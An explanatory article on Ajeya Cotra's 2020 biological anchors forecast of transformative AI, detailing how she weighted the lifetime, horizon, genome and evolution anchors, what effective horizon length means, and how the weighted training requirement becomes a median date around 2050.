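# How Ajeya Cotra weighted the short, medium and long horizon anchors in her 2020 AI forecast

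## The six anchors and what a training horizon is

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when artificial intelligence might become powerful enough to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, among other causes. She worked on the report from roughly May 2019 to July 2020 (Cotra 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*). When she posted it on the discussion forum LessWrong in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, she asked for feedback and warned that the numbers were still "very much in flux" and that the conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

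In a May 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra said Open Philanthropy needed the forecast mostly to learn whether transformative AI had a decent chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving within ten to twenty years. If it did, the organisation could direct its money to the institutions and methods of the day. If it was at least 30 years away, slower investments such as working with high school students would start to look better.

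### The question

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra measured this change by economic growth, with TAI making the world economy double about every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She preferred the term to the more common "artificial general intelligence", a program that can do everything a human can, because a system with a few gaps in its abilities could still transform the economy.

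A definition by effects doesn't specify what the software looks like, and Cotra needed a specific system to estimate its cost. She therefore pictured many copies of one large trained model, similar to OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, working across the economy. She then asked in which year an AI project could afford the computation to train that model.

The forecast depends on two quantities. The first, the 2020 training requirement, is the amount of computation that training would take with the algorithms and architectures of 2020. The second is how much computation a project can buy in each later year, given falling prices, growing budgets and better algorithms. The six anchors concern the training requirement, which is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer, and 1e31 FLOP means a 1 followed by 31 zeros.

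Forecasts of this kind go back to the 1990s. Cotra told Filan that writers such as Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil had estimated the brain's computing power and extended the trend in hardware prices to find the year when a computer that powerful would become cheap. That put human-level AI between 2010 and 2030. She thought they had left out the larger expense, which is finding the right program to run on that computer. In machine learning, training is the search for that program. Her anchors are six guesses at how much computation the search would take.

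### The six anchors

Most of the anchors start from the same estimate of the brain's computation. A human brain has something like 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, each fires about once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one to ten FLOP. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had studied this conversion in detail, and she took her central figure of 1e15 FLOP per second from his work. She then guessed that a transformative model built in 2020 would need ten times as much, or 1e16, after two adjustments. The model could be somewhat less capable than a person and still be transformative, which lowers the requirement by about a factor of ten. But human engineering tends to lag behind evolution (a camera is still a poor eye for its size and cost), and she estimated that this raises the requirement by about a factor of 100.

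The **lifetime anchor** assumes that training TAI takes about as much computation as one human brain performs between birth and age 32. That is 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 1e24 FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Cotra set the median a thousand times higher, at about 1e27 FLOP, largely because machine learning models need far more examples than people do. She then gave less weight to amounts so small that some company would probably have used them already, which moved the median to about 1e28 FLOP.

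Under the **short horizon anchor**, training TAI takes about 1e31 FLOP. The neural network runs on about ten times the computation of the brain and has as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) as present-day networks of that size would have. The amount of training data follows from the parameter count. Feedback arrives after 1 to 1,000 seconds of the model's experience.

The **medium horizon anchor** is about 3e34 FLOP. The network is the same, but the model must act for 1,000 to 1 million seconds (roughly 17 minutes to 12 days) before the feedback is informative.

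The **long horizon anchor** is about 1e38 FLOP. It again assumes the same network, but with feedback only after 1 million to 1 billion seconds. The upper end is about 32 years.

Under the **genome anchor**, training takes about 3e33 FLOP. The model uses as much computation to run as in the three horizon anchors, but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. With fewer parameters, it needs less data, which greatly reduces the computation needed for training. Cotra gave it a long horizon, between 1 and 32 years, reasoning that evolution tuned the genome over whole generations.

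The **evolution anchor** assumes that training TAI takes as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared, about 1e41 FLOP. Cotra took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode worm, running at 10,000 FLOP per second, with 1e21 of them alive at any time. Multiplying these figures by some 1e16 seconds of evolution gives the total.

The medians of the lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of at least ten trillion. The short, medium and long horizon anchors sit between them, and Cotra gave those three a combined 65% of her probability. The three describe the same network, so they differ only in their horizon.

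### What a horizon is

Training adjusts a model's parameters, and some signal then has to show whether the adjustment helped. The effective horizon length is how long the model must act before that signal arrives. Cotra measured it in subjective seconds, where one subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. Epoch AI, a research group that published a guide to the report in 2022, repeats her example of a language model. People read about three or four words a second, so a subjective second for the model is the time it takes to process three or four words. A fast computer may do that in a millisecond, because the unit measures the model's experience rather than clock time.

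When Filan asked which inputs mattered most, Cotra ranked the brain estimate first and the horizon second, and explained the horizon by asking what counts as one data point. For a language model, it can be a single word, because the model predicts the next word and gets immediate feedback. A StarCraft program may play a ten-minute game and get feedback only at the end, when it wins or loses. A student, or a model, may work on a difficult maths problem for an hour before checking the answer. Her extreme case was evolution, in which an animal's whole life, lasting some years, is one data point, determined by whether the animal reproduces.

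The horizon need not equal the length of the task, which is why Cotra calls it "effective". Her toy example is a simulated body with many joints that earns a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Most of what it has to learn is how to move at all, and feedback on that is nearly immediate. It has little to learn about going left, but each of those lessons takes 10,000 steps. If 99% of the lessons take one step and 1% take 10,000, the average is about 100 steps. That is far below 10,000 but a hundred times what the quick lessons alone would need, so a small share of slow lessons can account for most of the steps. Cotra was unsure how well the toy example carries over to real training.

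Cotra's horizon describes how slowly feedback arrives during training. Readers may confuse it with the newer "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR tracks, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a finished model can complete reliably. A model with a short horizon in Cotra's sense may still manage long tasks if its skills carry over.

### Horizon and noise

Slow feedback is easy to confuse with unreliable feedback, a point Filan raised, and Cotra answered with two examples. In the first, a model labels pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and a coin flip decides whether it receives feedback on each label. With half the feedback missing, the model needs more pictures, but no guess depends on any other, so a large computer can process the extra pictures at the same time and average out the noise. In the second, a machine has to walk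 to the kitchen, put on a pot of coffee, wait for it to boil and pour a cup, and it receives feedback only at the end. Although that feedback is perfectly accurate, the steps have to happen in order before the machine can learn anything, unless the designers add rewards for partial progress.

Filan then asked why it matters whether computation runs in parallel or in series if the aim is only to count the total, since both use FLOP. Cotra replied that her estimate of data requirements came from existing models, whose tasks already contain noise. She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy, but not that their horizons would stay the same, because horizons were already getting longer. The Atari-playing systems of 2015 had horizons of about seven seconds, while by 2020 the systems for StarCraft and Dota 2 had horizons of five to ten minutes. Extrapolating from the tasks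 of 2020 would therefore underestimate future horizons, so she gave the horizon its own term in the formula and left the noise inside the data estimate.

The interview makes this separation more clearly than the report does. The report's definition, which the AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reproduces at length, is based on how much data a model must process to tell whether a change improved it, and it lists noisy signals and rare but important inputs among the things that lengthen a horizon. By that definition, a coin-flip ImageNet would also have a longer horizon. The bands make most sense on the interview's narrower reading because their limits are lengths of time. The lower limit is close to the quickest feedback in 2020 training, and the upper limit is longer than an early human needed to grow up and have children.

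### The formula

For the three horizon anchors, Cotra computes the cost of training as a product:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon in subjective seconds × number of data points

The number of data points depends on the size of the model through a scaling law, an empirical rule fitted to existing models:

number of data points = K × (number of parameters)^α

Her central value for the exponent α was about 0.8, and in a worked example she set the constant K at 1,700. With an exponent of 0.8, a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. It also uses ten times as much compute for each second of training, so the total training compute rises roughly sixtyfold.

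Here is the medium horizon case with her central values.

1. The brain runs at about 1e15 FLOP per second and the model at ten times that, so the first term is 1e16.
2. The middle of the medium band is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 subjective seconds.
3. Networks of the time performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input, and Cotra expected 0.1 to 10 such passes per second. From this she put the parameter count about 30 times below the FLOP per second, at 3e14.
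4. The scaling law then gives 1,700 × (3e14)^0.8, or about 6.5e14 data points. That is roughly two per parameter.
5. Multiplying 1e16 by 32,000 by 6.5e14 gives about 2e35 FLOP.

Her published median is 3e34, about seven times lower. Cotra multiplied whole probability distributions, with wide spreads on model size and the scaling law, whereas these steps multiply central values. The median of a product of distributions need not equal the product of their medians, which probably explains the gap. The gap is small compared with the range of her overall estimate of the training requirement, which she told Filan spanned about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

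### Three bands, a thousand times apart

Cotra divided the range of plausible horizons, from one second to one billion seconds, into three bands, and she admitted that the divisions were somewhat arbitrary. Each band covers a factor of 1,000. Within a band she spread the probability evenly over the factors of ten, so a horizon of 1 to 10 seconds is as likely as one of 100 to 1,000 seconds. The midpoint of a band is therefore the square root of the product of its two ends, which for the short band is √(1 × 1,000), or about 32 seconds.

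| Anchor | Horizon in subjective seconds | Midpoint | A task in this band | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 to 1,000 | 32 seconds | a ten-minute StarCraft game | 1e31 |
| Medium | 1,000 to 1 million | 8.8 hours | an hour-long maths problem | 3e34 |
| Long | 1 million to 1 billion | 1 year | an animal's life up to reproduction | 1e38 |

(The report prints 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long band. That must be a slip, since the bands are meant to be equally wide and a one-year midpoint only works with a lower end of 1 million seconds.)

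Each midpoint is 1,000 times the one before it. The formula multiplies by the horizon, so each step up the table should require about 1,000 times as much training compute. The published medians rise by about 3,000 times per step, probably because of rounding and the spread of the other inputs. Epoch AI lists 1e32 for the short anchor and 1e37 for the long one, which implies steps of about 300 times.

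At 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, the median training compute for the short horizon anchor would have cost $100 trillion, more than the world economy produced that year. The median for the medium horizon anchor would have cost about 3,000 times as much. The difference comes from the horizon length, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty about these anchors. She considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and a year later she told Filan that nobody had yet studied the horizon length directly.

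## The weights Cotra chose and her reasons

The six anchors are so far apart that the forecast depends heavily on how likely each one is to be right. Cotra weighted each anchor by her probability that it describes the least computation needed to train TAI with 2020 methods. She reserved 10% for the possibility that training TAI would take more computation than any of the six implies.

| Anchor, cheapest first | Weight | This anchor or a cheaper one |
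|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 10% | 35% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% |
| More than all six | 10% | 100% |

Cotra gave the short horizon anchor a weight of 20% and the long horizon anchor 15% in her report, and she repeated both figures in a comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*. Some summaries swap the two weights, including Epoch AI's, and the French AI safety centre CeSIA copied Epoch's numbers into its textbook.

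Cotra thought there was about an 80% chance that the computation for long-horizon training would be enough. But she gave the long horizon anchor a weight of only 15%, because the weights concern the smallest amount of computation that would be enough, and she expected researchers to find a method that needed less.

### Working down from the expensive end

Cotra began with the anchor that required the most computation, and put the chance that as much computation as evolution used would be enough at about 90%. By 2020, neural networks could already recognise objects and control limbs, which natural selection had pushed animals to do well, and training them had taken vastly less computation. By her count, training the StarCraft program AlphaStar took less computation than one second of evolution. If engineers were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar ought to be about as capable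 as the first tiny jellyfish-like animals. Evolution was also wasteful in ways that engineers could avoid, because population sizes depended on how many animals a habitat could feed, and an animal's success in reproducing was often a matter of luck. Cotra thought someone could defend a 25% chance that this much computation would not be enough, but she couldn't see how anyone could justify 50%.

She then asked the same question about the long horizon anchor, which she called a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. It assumes that data requirements keep growing as they have so far and that researchers find no shortcut around the long wait for feedback.

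Cotra saw two ways the long horizon anchor's compute could still be too little. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), adjusts all of a model's parameters slightly after each batch of data, and it might get stuck before it reaches a transformative model. Her numbers could also be off, for instance if the brain is much more powerful than she thought. She had no strong reason to expect either. SGD had already produced useful models, including language models, and her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which didn't seem obviously wrong to her. She settled on an 80% probability that the long horizon anchor's compute, or less, would be enough, and could imagine someone else saying one third.

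That left 80% to divide among five anchors. She gave 35% to the three that required the least compute, 30% to the medium horizon and 15% to the long horizon.

### What short-horizon models could do

Cotra thought models with short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, at least 5% of paid work. Her main example is a customer service line. A company would start with a language model that writes passable English and train it further to predict what human agents say in recorded calls. It would then put the model on live calls, with a person ready to step in, and keep improving it with customers' ratings. A call lasts a few minutes, so the horizon should be no longer than that. Cotra expected it to be much shorter, since most of the training goes into producing sensible English, and the model can usually produce a good reply without taking the rest of the call into account.

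Programming looked similar, because tools that suggested the next piece of code were already on sale in 2020, and their makers could train them further on quick signals such as whether the code runs and passes its tests. Cotra also listed personal assistants, research assistants and dextrous factory work. These jobs consist of short, repetitive pieces, which makes it easy to collect training data or build a practice environment.

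Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next could account for nearly all of the computation needed for training. A model has to learn useful concepts to predict well, and it might then need very little extra training to apply them to longer tasks. She found this plausible enough to give the short horizon anchor a 20% weight. When a reader suggested that a scaled-up GPT might be transformative, she replied that the way to express that view was to put heavy weight on this anchor. She herself guessed that TAI would need longer horizons than GPT-3 did, and she had seen no clear evidence to the contrary.

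### Learning to learn

Cotra's case for longer horizons starts with how much more training models need than people. Professional StarCraft and Dota players train for a few years. Cotra estimated that AlphaStar trained for 400,000 subjective years on StarCraft, and OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota program, for 7,000 on Dota. GPT-3 had read for the equivalent of about 3,000 years and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that uses language.

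She doubted that a model which learned this slowly could be transformative. Her definition of TAI requires economic growth to speed up tenfold, and she saw two ways for one model to cause that. It could take over a wide range of jobs, in which case it would have to pick up new skills at work about as fast as a new employee. Or it could do the hardest parts of science and engineering, in which case it would have to master new ideas with very little human help, because human researchers couldn't keep up. In both cases, it would meet problems that its training data didn't cover. (She gave up this premise in 2022.)

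SGD had been in use for decades without becoming dramatically more efficient with data, so Cotra thought it unlikely that researchers would soon write a learning algorithm as efficient as a person. The alternative was meta-learning, in which SGD trains a model on the task of learning until the model has its own, faster way of picking up new skills. Meta-learning can require a long horizon because the trainer has to let the model try to learn something to find out whether a change has made it a better learner. If the skill takes a month to learn, each data point is a month long.

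Cotra saw a parallel in evolution. She believed that natural selection had improved animals' ability to learn over hundreds of millions of generations, with an average generation lasting several months or years. Without a better guide, she took that generation length as the natural horizon for training efficient learners.

She checked this against what had and hadn't happened by 2020. Nobody had trained a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, and she worked out what it would cost. People need hours of play to get good at a new game, so she used a horizon of one subjective hour. She guessed that the model could be smaller than a mouse brain but would have to be larger than a bee's, with 3 billion parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The formula for the horizon anchors then gives

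3,600 × 1e11 × 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 2e25 FLOP,

or about $200 million at her 2020 price. (Her printed formula has 1e11 where the number of parameters belongs, but only 3e9 gives her answer.) Few people would pay that much for a model that learns video games, so she wasn't surprised that nobody had built one. This fits her view, though it would fit just as well if meta-learning didn't work at any price.

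### Why medium got the most

Cotra started from a horizon of months or years and listed several ways to shorten it. People can reward behaviour they expect to pay off later, just as parents praise a child for doing homework. A model can learn short steps of reasoning and chain them into a long argument, and researchers can then train it to produce the conclusion directly. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero learned in a similar way. Some skills also carry over from short problems to long ones. For example, a model that has learned the rules of arithmetic on small numbers should be able to add large numbers.

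Some long-term skills may also be simple enough to need few examples. A game of Dota takes about 20 minutes, but Cotra reports that OpenAI's program played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre strategy. And some valuable work naturally comes in pieces that take hours or days. A venture capitalist, for instance, studies one company, decides whether to invest and moves on to the next.

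Real training would mix short data points with long ones, as in Cotra's example of the jointed body that has to move left. If 1% of the data points last a year, the average horizon is at least 3.7 days, which is in the medium band, even if all the others last a second. If 10% last a year, the average is over a month, which is in the long band. Cotra also tried a model in which a fraction q of the data points last one second, the same fraction of the rest last ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. With q at 0.8 the average horizon is 15 minutes, and with q at 0.2 it is 4.4 years. She had no way to measure q. She started out thinking that the long data points would account for most of the training compute, and ended up very unsure. Different intuitions on this point seemed to explain much of the disagreement among the people she had talked to.

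Cotra gave the medium horizon 30%, her largest weight, because she found it highly plausible that such methods could shorten the natural horizon for meta-learning enough to reach the medium band. If the natural horizon is several months, that requires a reduction by a factor of 100 to 1,000, while reaching the short band requires a factor of 100,000 to 1 million. She also expected that models trained over hours or days could do much more important work than models trained over seconds or minutes.

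The three horizon weights together imply a median horizon of about five subjective hours. The short band has 20 of the 65 percentage points, so the median falls 12.5 points into the medium band's 30. Cotra spread the probability evenly over factors of ten, which puts the median at about 18,000 seconds.

In a comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra said she gave the long horizon and evolution anchors less weight because they fit the evidence as a whole less well. A reader also questioned her assumption that doubling the horizon doubles the data needed. She agreed that this was a big uncertainty, and said it had led her to put more weight on the short horizon and on the possibility that all six anchors are too low.

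The trend she described to Filan, from Atari in 2015 to Dota and StarCraft in 2020, also favours longer horizons. She based these horizons on the discount rate, a setting that determines how much a program values later rewards relative to immediate ones. The horizons grew roughly 40- to 90-fold in five years, and another increase of that size would bring them to about 4 to 14 hours. Using the figure in her report for Dota, two minutes, the same calculation gives only about half an hour, which is still in the medium band. A trend based on two points is unreliable, and Cotra relied only on its direction.

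Cotra kept her weights fixed, though she wrote that a more accurate model would shift probability toward shorter horizons over time. She expected the methods for shortening horizons to take years to develop, so that horizons of a few minutes would be more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020.

### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor would be right if a model could learn about as efficiently as a child. Cotra gave it 5%, mainly because existing models learned much more slowly. Models that were nowhere near transformative had already used between 100 and 10,000 human lifetimes of experience. She saw two ways the anchor could still be right. First, a model thousands of times smaller than she expected might be enough, if it also got feedback within about ten seconds. But that would make human designs much more efficient than the brain, and she saw no reason to expect that based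 on other technologies. Second, within two to five years, researchers might find a way to train a brain-sized model on far less data, but she knew of no plausible way to do it. She told Filan she wasn't convinced by people who argued that a well-chosen curriculum would let a model learn the basics quickly and then teach itself.

One reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* thought Cotra had the analogy with biology wrong. He compared a human lifetime to a whole training run, and the genome to the handful of settings that researchers choose before the run starts. He thought researchers could find good settings in 10 to 100 attempts rather than millions, which would take 1e25 to 1e26 FLOP in total, less than even Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor. He admitted that this range was a guess. It also depends on researchers finding a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which Cotra thought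 unlikely.

For the genome anchor to be literally right, researchers would need a network that performs millions of operations per parameter at each step, whereas ordinary networks perform between 1 and 100. Nobody built models like that. Cotra reasoned that, because they would have cost much less to train, researchers would already be using them if they were easy to design. The video game example also counted against the anchor. A mouse has about as much DNA as a person, and with one data point per byte of it, the game-learning model would have cost only $2 million to $3 million, so somebody should have managed to build it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* raises a simpler doubt about using genome size at all, because the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than the human one.

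Cotra still gave the genome anchor 10%, twice as much as the lifetime anchor, because she thought the size of the genome might also indicate how much of an ordinary neural network's training has to be over long horizons. The genome is small, so there may not be very much to learn over horizons of years.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor 10%, the difference between the 90% and the 80% she had already settled on. It covers cases in which the long horizon assumptions turn out too optimistic because the model has to be much larger than the brain, data needs grow faster than expected or horizons are even longer. She had spent the least time on this anchor. She decided not to lower its compute estimate to allow for the ways engineers might improve on evolution, partly because she might have missed some of evolution's computation, such as what went on in the cells of animals with hardly any neurons.

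### The discount for cheap training

Some of the anchors gave a real chance that TAI needed no more computation than companies had already bought. Cotra thought this unlikely, because a company that could have trained such a model would probably have done so, or would at least have trained something with a large economic effect. Within every anchor, she therefore removed all the probability below 1e23 FLOP, which is what AlphaStar's training used at a cost of about $1 million, and left the probability above 1e27 FLOP unchanged. Between those points, the share she kept rises linearly with the logarithm of the requirement, so she kept a quarter of the original probability at 1e24 FLOP, half at 1e25 and three quarters at 1e26.

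In the interview with Filan, Cotra described the same discount in dollars. She had trouble believing that TAI could cost $1 million without anyone having built it, but she made no adjustment at $30 billion. At her 2020 price, 1e27 FLOP costs $10 billion, so the upper limits don't match exactly. She considered this a mild version of the argument, since in a fully efficient market someone would have paid the $30 billion too. Filan pointed out that a company worried about the risks to humanity might hold back, but Cotra didn't expect the companies to be that altruistic.

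People who thought TAI might be five years away objected that she trusted markets too much, and that she was ruling out their view in advance. She half agreed. She told Filan that she "sort of" was, though "not in an absolute sense". The discount took about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor, 10% from the short horizon anchor and less than 5% from each of the others. Undoing a 30% loss would only raise the lifetime anchor's weight from 5% to about 7%, so the market argument can't be the main reason that it is so low. (Elsewhere in the report Cotra calls the loss almost a factor of two, and on that figure the weight would be 10%.)

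The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the discount was one-sided. In a comment under *Draft report on AI timelines*, he granted that the boom in deep learning was smaller than one would expect if TAI were only one order of magnitude away. But he said it was also much bigger than one would expect if TAI were fifteen orders of magnitude away, and Cotra had made no matching cut at the high end. She replied that the market argument affects only a few orders of magnitude within an anchor, so she applied it within the anchor, whereas evidence against very high requirements counts against a whole anchor, so she lowered that anchor's weight. The two anchors that require the least compute have a combined weight of 25%, as do the two that require the most.

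Other readers asked what the market evidence was. One said that companies had spent far more on self-driving cars than AlphaStar cost to train, without getting the cars to work. Another answered that the money might have gone to salaries and other costs, and guessed that the networks in those cars were at least 100 times smaller than GPT-3. If so, those companies had never tested whether a much larger training run would work, and their failure is only weak evidence that it wouldn't.

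### A matter of judgement

Cotra told Filan that assigning the weights was "the most subjective and fraught part of the exercise", although equal weights gave her a similar median. Most of the criticism she had received was about the weights, and few people wanted to move an anchor. Some thought the lifetime anchor would work, and others thought nothing short of evolution would.

When Filan asked what could change her mind within five years, she suggested an experiment with a puzzle game like *Baba Is You*. The player pushes blocks around for up to an hour and gets no score or other feedback until solving the puzzle. By her reasoning, the horizon should be about as long as a good player needs to solve a puzzle, so training a model on thousands of such puzzles should take the amount of compute that horizon implies. If it took much less, she would move a lot of weight to the short horizon anchor.

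## How the weights produce a median of about 2050

The weights are probabilities, so Cotra could use them to combine the six anchors into a single distribution over the 2020 training requirement. Each anchor is itself a distribution. The 3e34 FLOP she gives for the medium horizon is its median, and the requirement could be far higher or lower even if that anchor is right.

### Adding up the anchors

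Cotra took a weighted sum. The probability that x FLOP would be enough to train TAI with 2020 methods is

P(x) = 0.05 × lifetime(x) + 0.20 × short(x) + 0.10 × genome(x) + 0.30 × medium(x) + 0.15 × long(x) + 0.10 × evolution(x)

Here lifetime(x) is the probability that x FLOP is enough if the lifetime anchor is right, and the other terms work the same way. The weights add up to 0.9, so the sum never passes 90%. She reserved the other 10% for higher requirements, and assumed that in that case nobody would build TAI this century. Her chart shows this case as an extra hump, but she placed it arbitrarily and it doesn't affect the dates.

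A quick way to find the median is to add up the weights, starting with the anchor that needs the least compute. The lifetime, short horizon and genome anchors total 35%. Reaching 50% takes another 15 points, which is half of the medium horizon anchor's 30, so the median falls in the middle of that anchor, at about 3e34 FLOP. Some summaries swap the short and long horizon weights. The first three anchors then total 30%, and the median falls two thirds of the way through the medium horizon anchor.

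This shortcut assumes that each anchor ends where the next begins, but they overlap a lot. In a reply under *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra said she had aimed for roughly five orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side of each anchor. A long-horizon model could take less compute to train than a typical short-horizon one if, for example, it could be much smaller than a brain.

To see how much the overlap matters, suppose that each anchor is a bell curve over orders of magnitude, with a 90% chance of lying within five of its median. The sum at 3e34 FLOP is then:

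| Anchor | Chance that 3e34 FLOP is enough | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 98% | 5% | 4.9 points |
| Short horizon | 88% | 20% | 17.5 points |
| Genome | 63% | 10% | 6.3 points |
| Medium horizon | 50% | 30% | 15.0 points |
| Long horizon | 12% | 15% | 1.8 points |
| Evolution | 1% | 10% | 0.1 points |
| Total | | | about 46% |

So the median is about 1e35 FLOP, a little higher than the shortcut gives. Swapping the short and long weights raises it to about 3e35. Both figures are well inside the medium horizon anchor's range. Cotra's actual curves aren't neat bell curves, and the genome anchor's is narrower than the others, so these numbers are only approximate.

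### From FLOP to a year

Cotra used three trends, all starting in 2025, to turn a requirement into a date. Each follows a logistic curve on a logarithmic scale, so it improves at a steady percentage rate at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

The first is the price of computation. In her spreadsheet a dollar buys 4e17 FLOP in 2025, and the price halves every 2.5 years until a dollar buys 1e24 FLOP, which is the ceiling. She told Filan that hardware had improved by 12 orders of magnitude over the previous 75 years, and that she guessed it would improve by half as many over the next 80. Progress on silicon chips seemed to be slowing, though something like optical computing could keep hardware improving.

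The second is spending on the largest training run. AlphaStar's $1 million run was the most expensive in any published paper, and Cotra thought unpublished runs might have cost a few times more. She expected spending to reach $1 billion by 2025. She expected it to reach the low hundreds of billions by 2040, since the big AI companies each had around $100 billion in cash and could borrow more.

Cotra based the spending ceiling on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which suggested that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. Transformative AI (TAI) would probably be worth more, so she allowed 1% of the largest economy's GDP a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. If a whole project costs five times as much as its final training run, the run can cost 1% of one year's GDP. Some people told her this was absurdly high, and others told her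 it was much less than TAI would be worth.

Growth in spending from $1 billion to the low hundreds of billions by 2040 implies a doubling about every two years, but Cotra used 2.5 years in the interview. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* reconstructs the 2.5-year figure as two-year doublings up to 2040, followed by slower growth as spending nears the ceiling.

The third trend is algorithmic progress, which reduces the amount of computation required. OpenAI had found that the computation needed to match a 2012 result on ImageNet halved every 16 months. Cotra expected slower progress for TAI, because researchers had worked directly on reducing the computation used in ImageNet training and couldn't do the same for a model nobody had trained yet. She chose halving times of about two to three years and capped the total reduction at between one and five orders of magnitude.

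The medium horizon requirement halves every two years and can fall by at most three orders of magnitude. Cheaper anchors have less room to improve, because she assumed that they were already closer to the best possible. She told Filan that algorithmic progress was probably the weakest of the three trends, and that she had made up the ceilings with "basically nothing to go on". (Growth in effective computation, which combines hardware, spending and algorithms, turned out to be faster than she assumed, according to the retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.)

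### Working out 2050

The calculation for 2050 is easy to follow if the trends run in straight lines until they hit their ceilings.

1. The price of computation halves ten times between 2025 and 2050. A dollar then buys about 1,000 times as much, or 4e20 FLOP.
2. Spending doubles ten times, from $1 billion to about $1 trillion. The US economy was worth about $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3% a year in the spreadsheet, so 1% of its GDP in 2050 is about $0.5 trillion. The largest run therefore costs somewhere between $0.5 trillion and $1 trillion, depending on how strictly the ceiling applies.
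3. Multiplying the two gives 2e32 to 4e32 FLOP.
4. Halving every two years for 25 years would cut the medium horizon requirement about 6,000-fold, but the ceiling limits the cut to 1,000-fold. Its median falls from 3e34 to 3e31 FLOP.

In 2050, then, the largest run uses about ten times the computation that the medium horizon anchor calls for. The same method gives the figures for earlier years:

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training run | FLOP it buys | Medium horizon median |
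|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4e17 | $1 billion | 4e26 | 3e34 |
| 2035 | 6e18 | $16 billion | 1e29 | 9e32 |
| 2045 | 1e20 | $260 billion | 3e31 | 3e31 |
| 2050 | 4e20 | $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion | 2e32 to 4e32 | 3e31 |

While all three trends continue at their full rates, the gap between the computation TAI needs and the computation a project can buy shrinks tenfold about every two and a half years, so a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude in FLOP becomes a range of decades.

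On these straight lines, the largest run reaches the medium horizon median in 2045, several years before Cotra's own median date. This is partly because her spreadsheet uses logistic curves, which start to bend well before they reach their ceilings, so in 2045 its projects can afford less computation and algorithms have improved less. Reaching the medium horizon median also isn't quite the same as reaching a 50% probability overall, as the weighted sum showed, and the other anchors have their own rates of algorithmic progress.

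Her full calculation uses each anchor's whole distribution. For each year, she shifts the distribution down by that anchor's algorithmic progress, finds the share below the amount of computation affordable that year, multiplies that share by the anchor's weight, and adds up the results. She uses single figures for each year's price of computation, spending and algorithmic progress, so all the uncertainty in the dates comes from the 2020 training requirement. A reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* suggested using a broad distribution for algorithmic progress as well. Cotra agreed that this would be the proper method and that the distribution should be pretty wide.

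### The dates that came out

Epoch AI lists the results. The probability that someone could afford the computation is about 8% by 2030, 10% by 2031, 47% by 2050, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. (*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives 46% for 2050, and Cotra gave Filan a median of 2053. She was still adjusting the numbers.)

The probability for 2100 depends partly on the 10% Cotra set aside for the possibility that the requirements exceed all six anchors. To allow roughly for breakthroughs, she had this share shrink to 3% by 2100 in the spreadsheet, with the difference divided among the anchors in proportion to their weights. When she held the share at 10% during the interview, the probability for 2100 dropped from about 80% to 70%.

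These are all probabilities that a project could pay for the training run, not that TAI would exist. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, summarized Cotra's reasons for expecting a difference under *Draft report on AI timelines*. TAI could arrive after the computation becomes affordable because a project also needs data, training environments and human feedback. The trained model might not be reliable enough to use, and regulation, a catastrophe or a loss of interest in AI could delay research.

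TAI could also come sooner. Several specialised systems might together transform the economy before any single model could. A single model might do so while being far better than people at some things and far worse at others. The three trends might also slow down but continue past Cotra's ceilings.

Filan raised another possible delay, which was that a training run might take decades to finish even if a project could afford it. Cotra replied that researchers had found they could often process many data points at once, so 100 million data points might take only 1,000 steps. She thought this would probably work for the anchors that needed less compute, but she was unsure about the long horizon and evolution anchors. In her report, she expected that a long-horizon model would need to take thousands of steps per second, far more than at human speed, or training would take too long.

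There is little time before 2030 to find a cheaper route to TAI, so the obstacles matter more in the early years. Cotra therefore thought her probabilities were too high for those years and too low for later ones. She guessed that the two effects cancelled out around the middle, and she rounded the median to 2050. Epoch AI adds that a round number avoids suggesting too much precision.

Her other estimates shifted slightly in the direction this reasoning implies. The spreadsheet gave a probability of about 20% by 2036, and her best guess for TAI itself was 18%. For 2100, the spreadsheet gave 78% and her estimate was about 80%. When a reader asked by what year there was a 10% chance of TAI, she said between 2031 and 2036.

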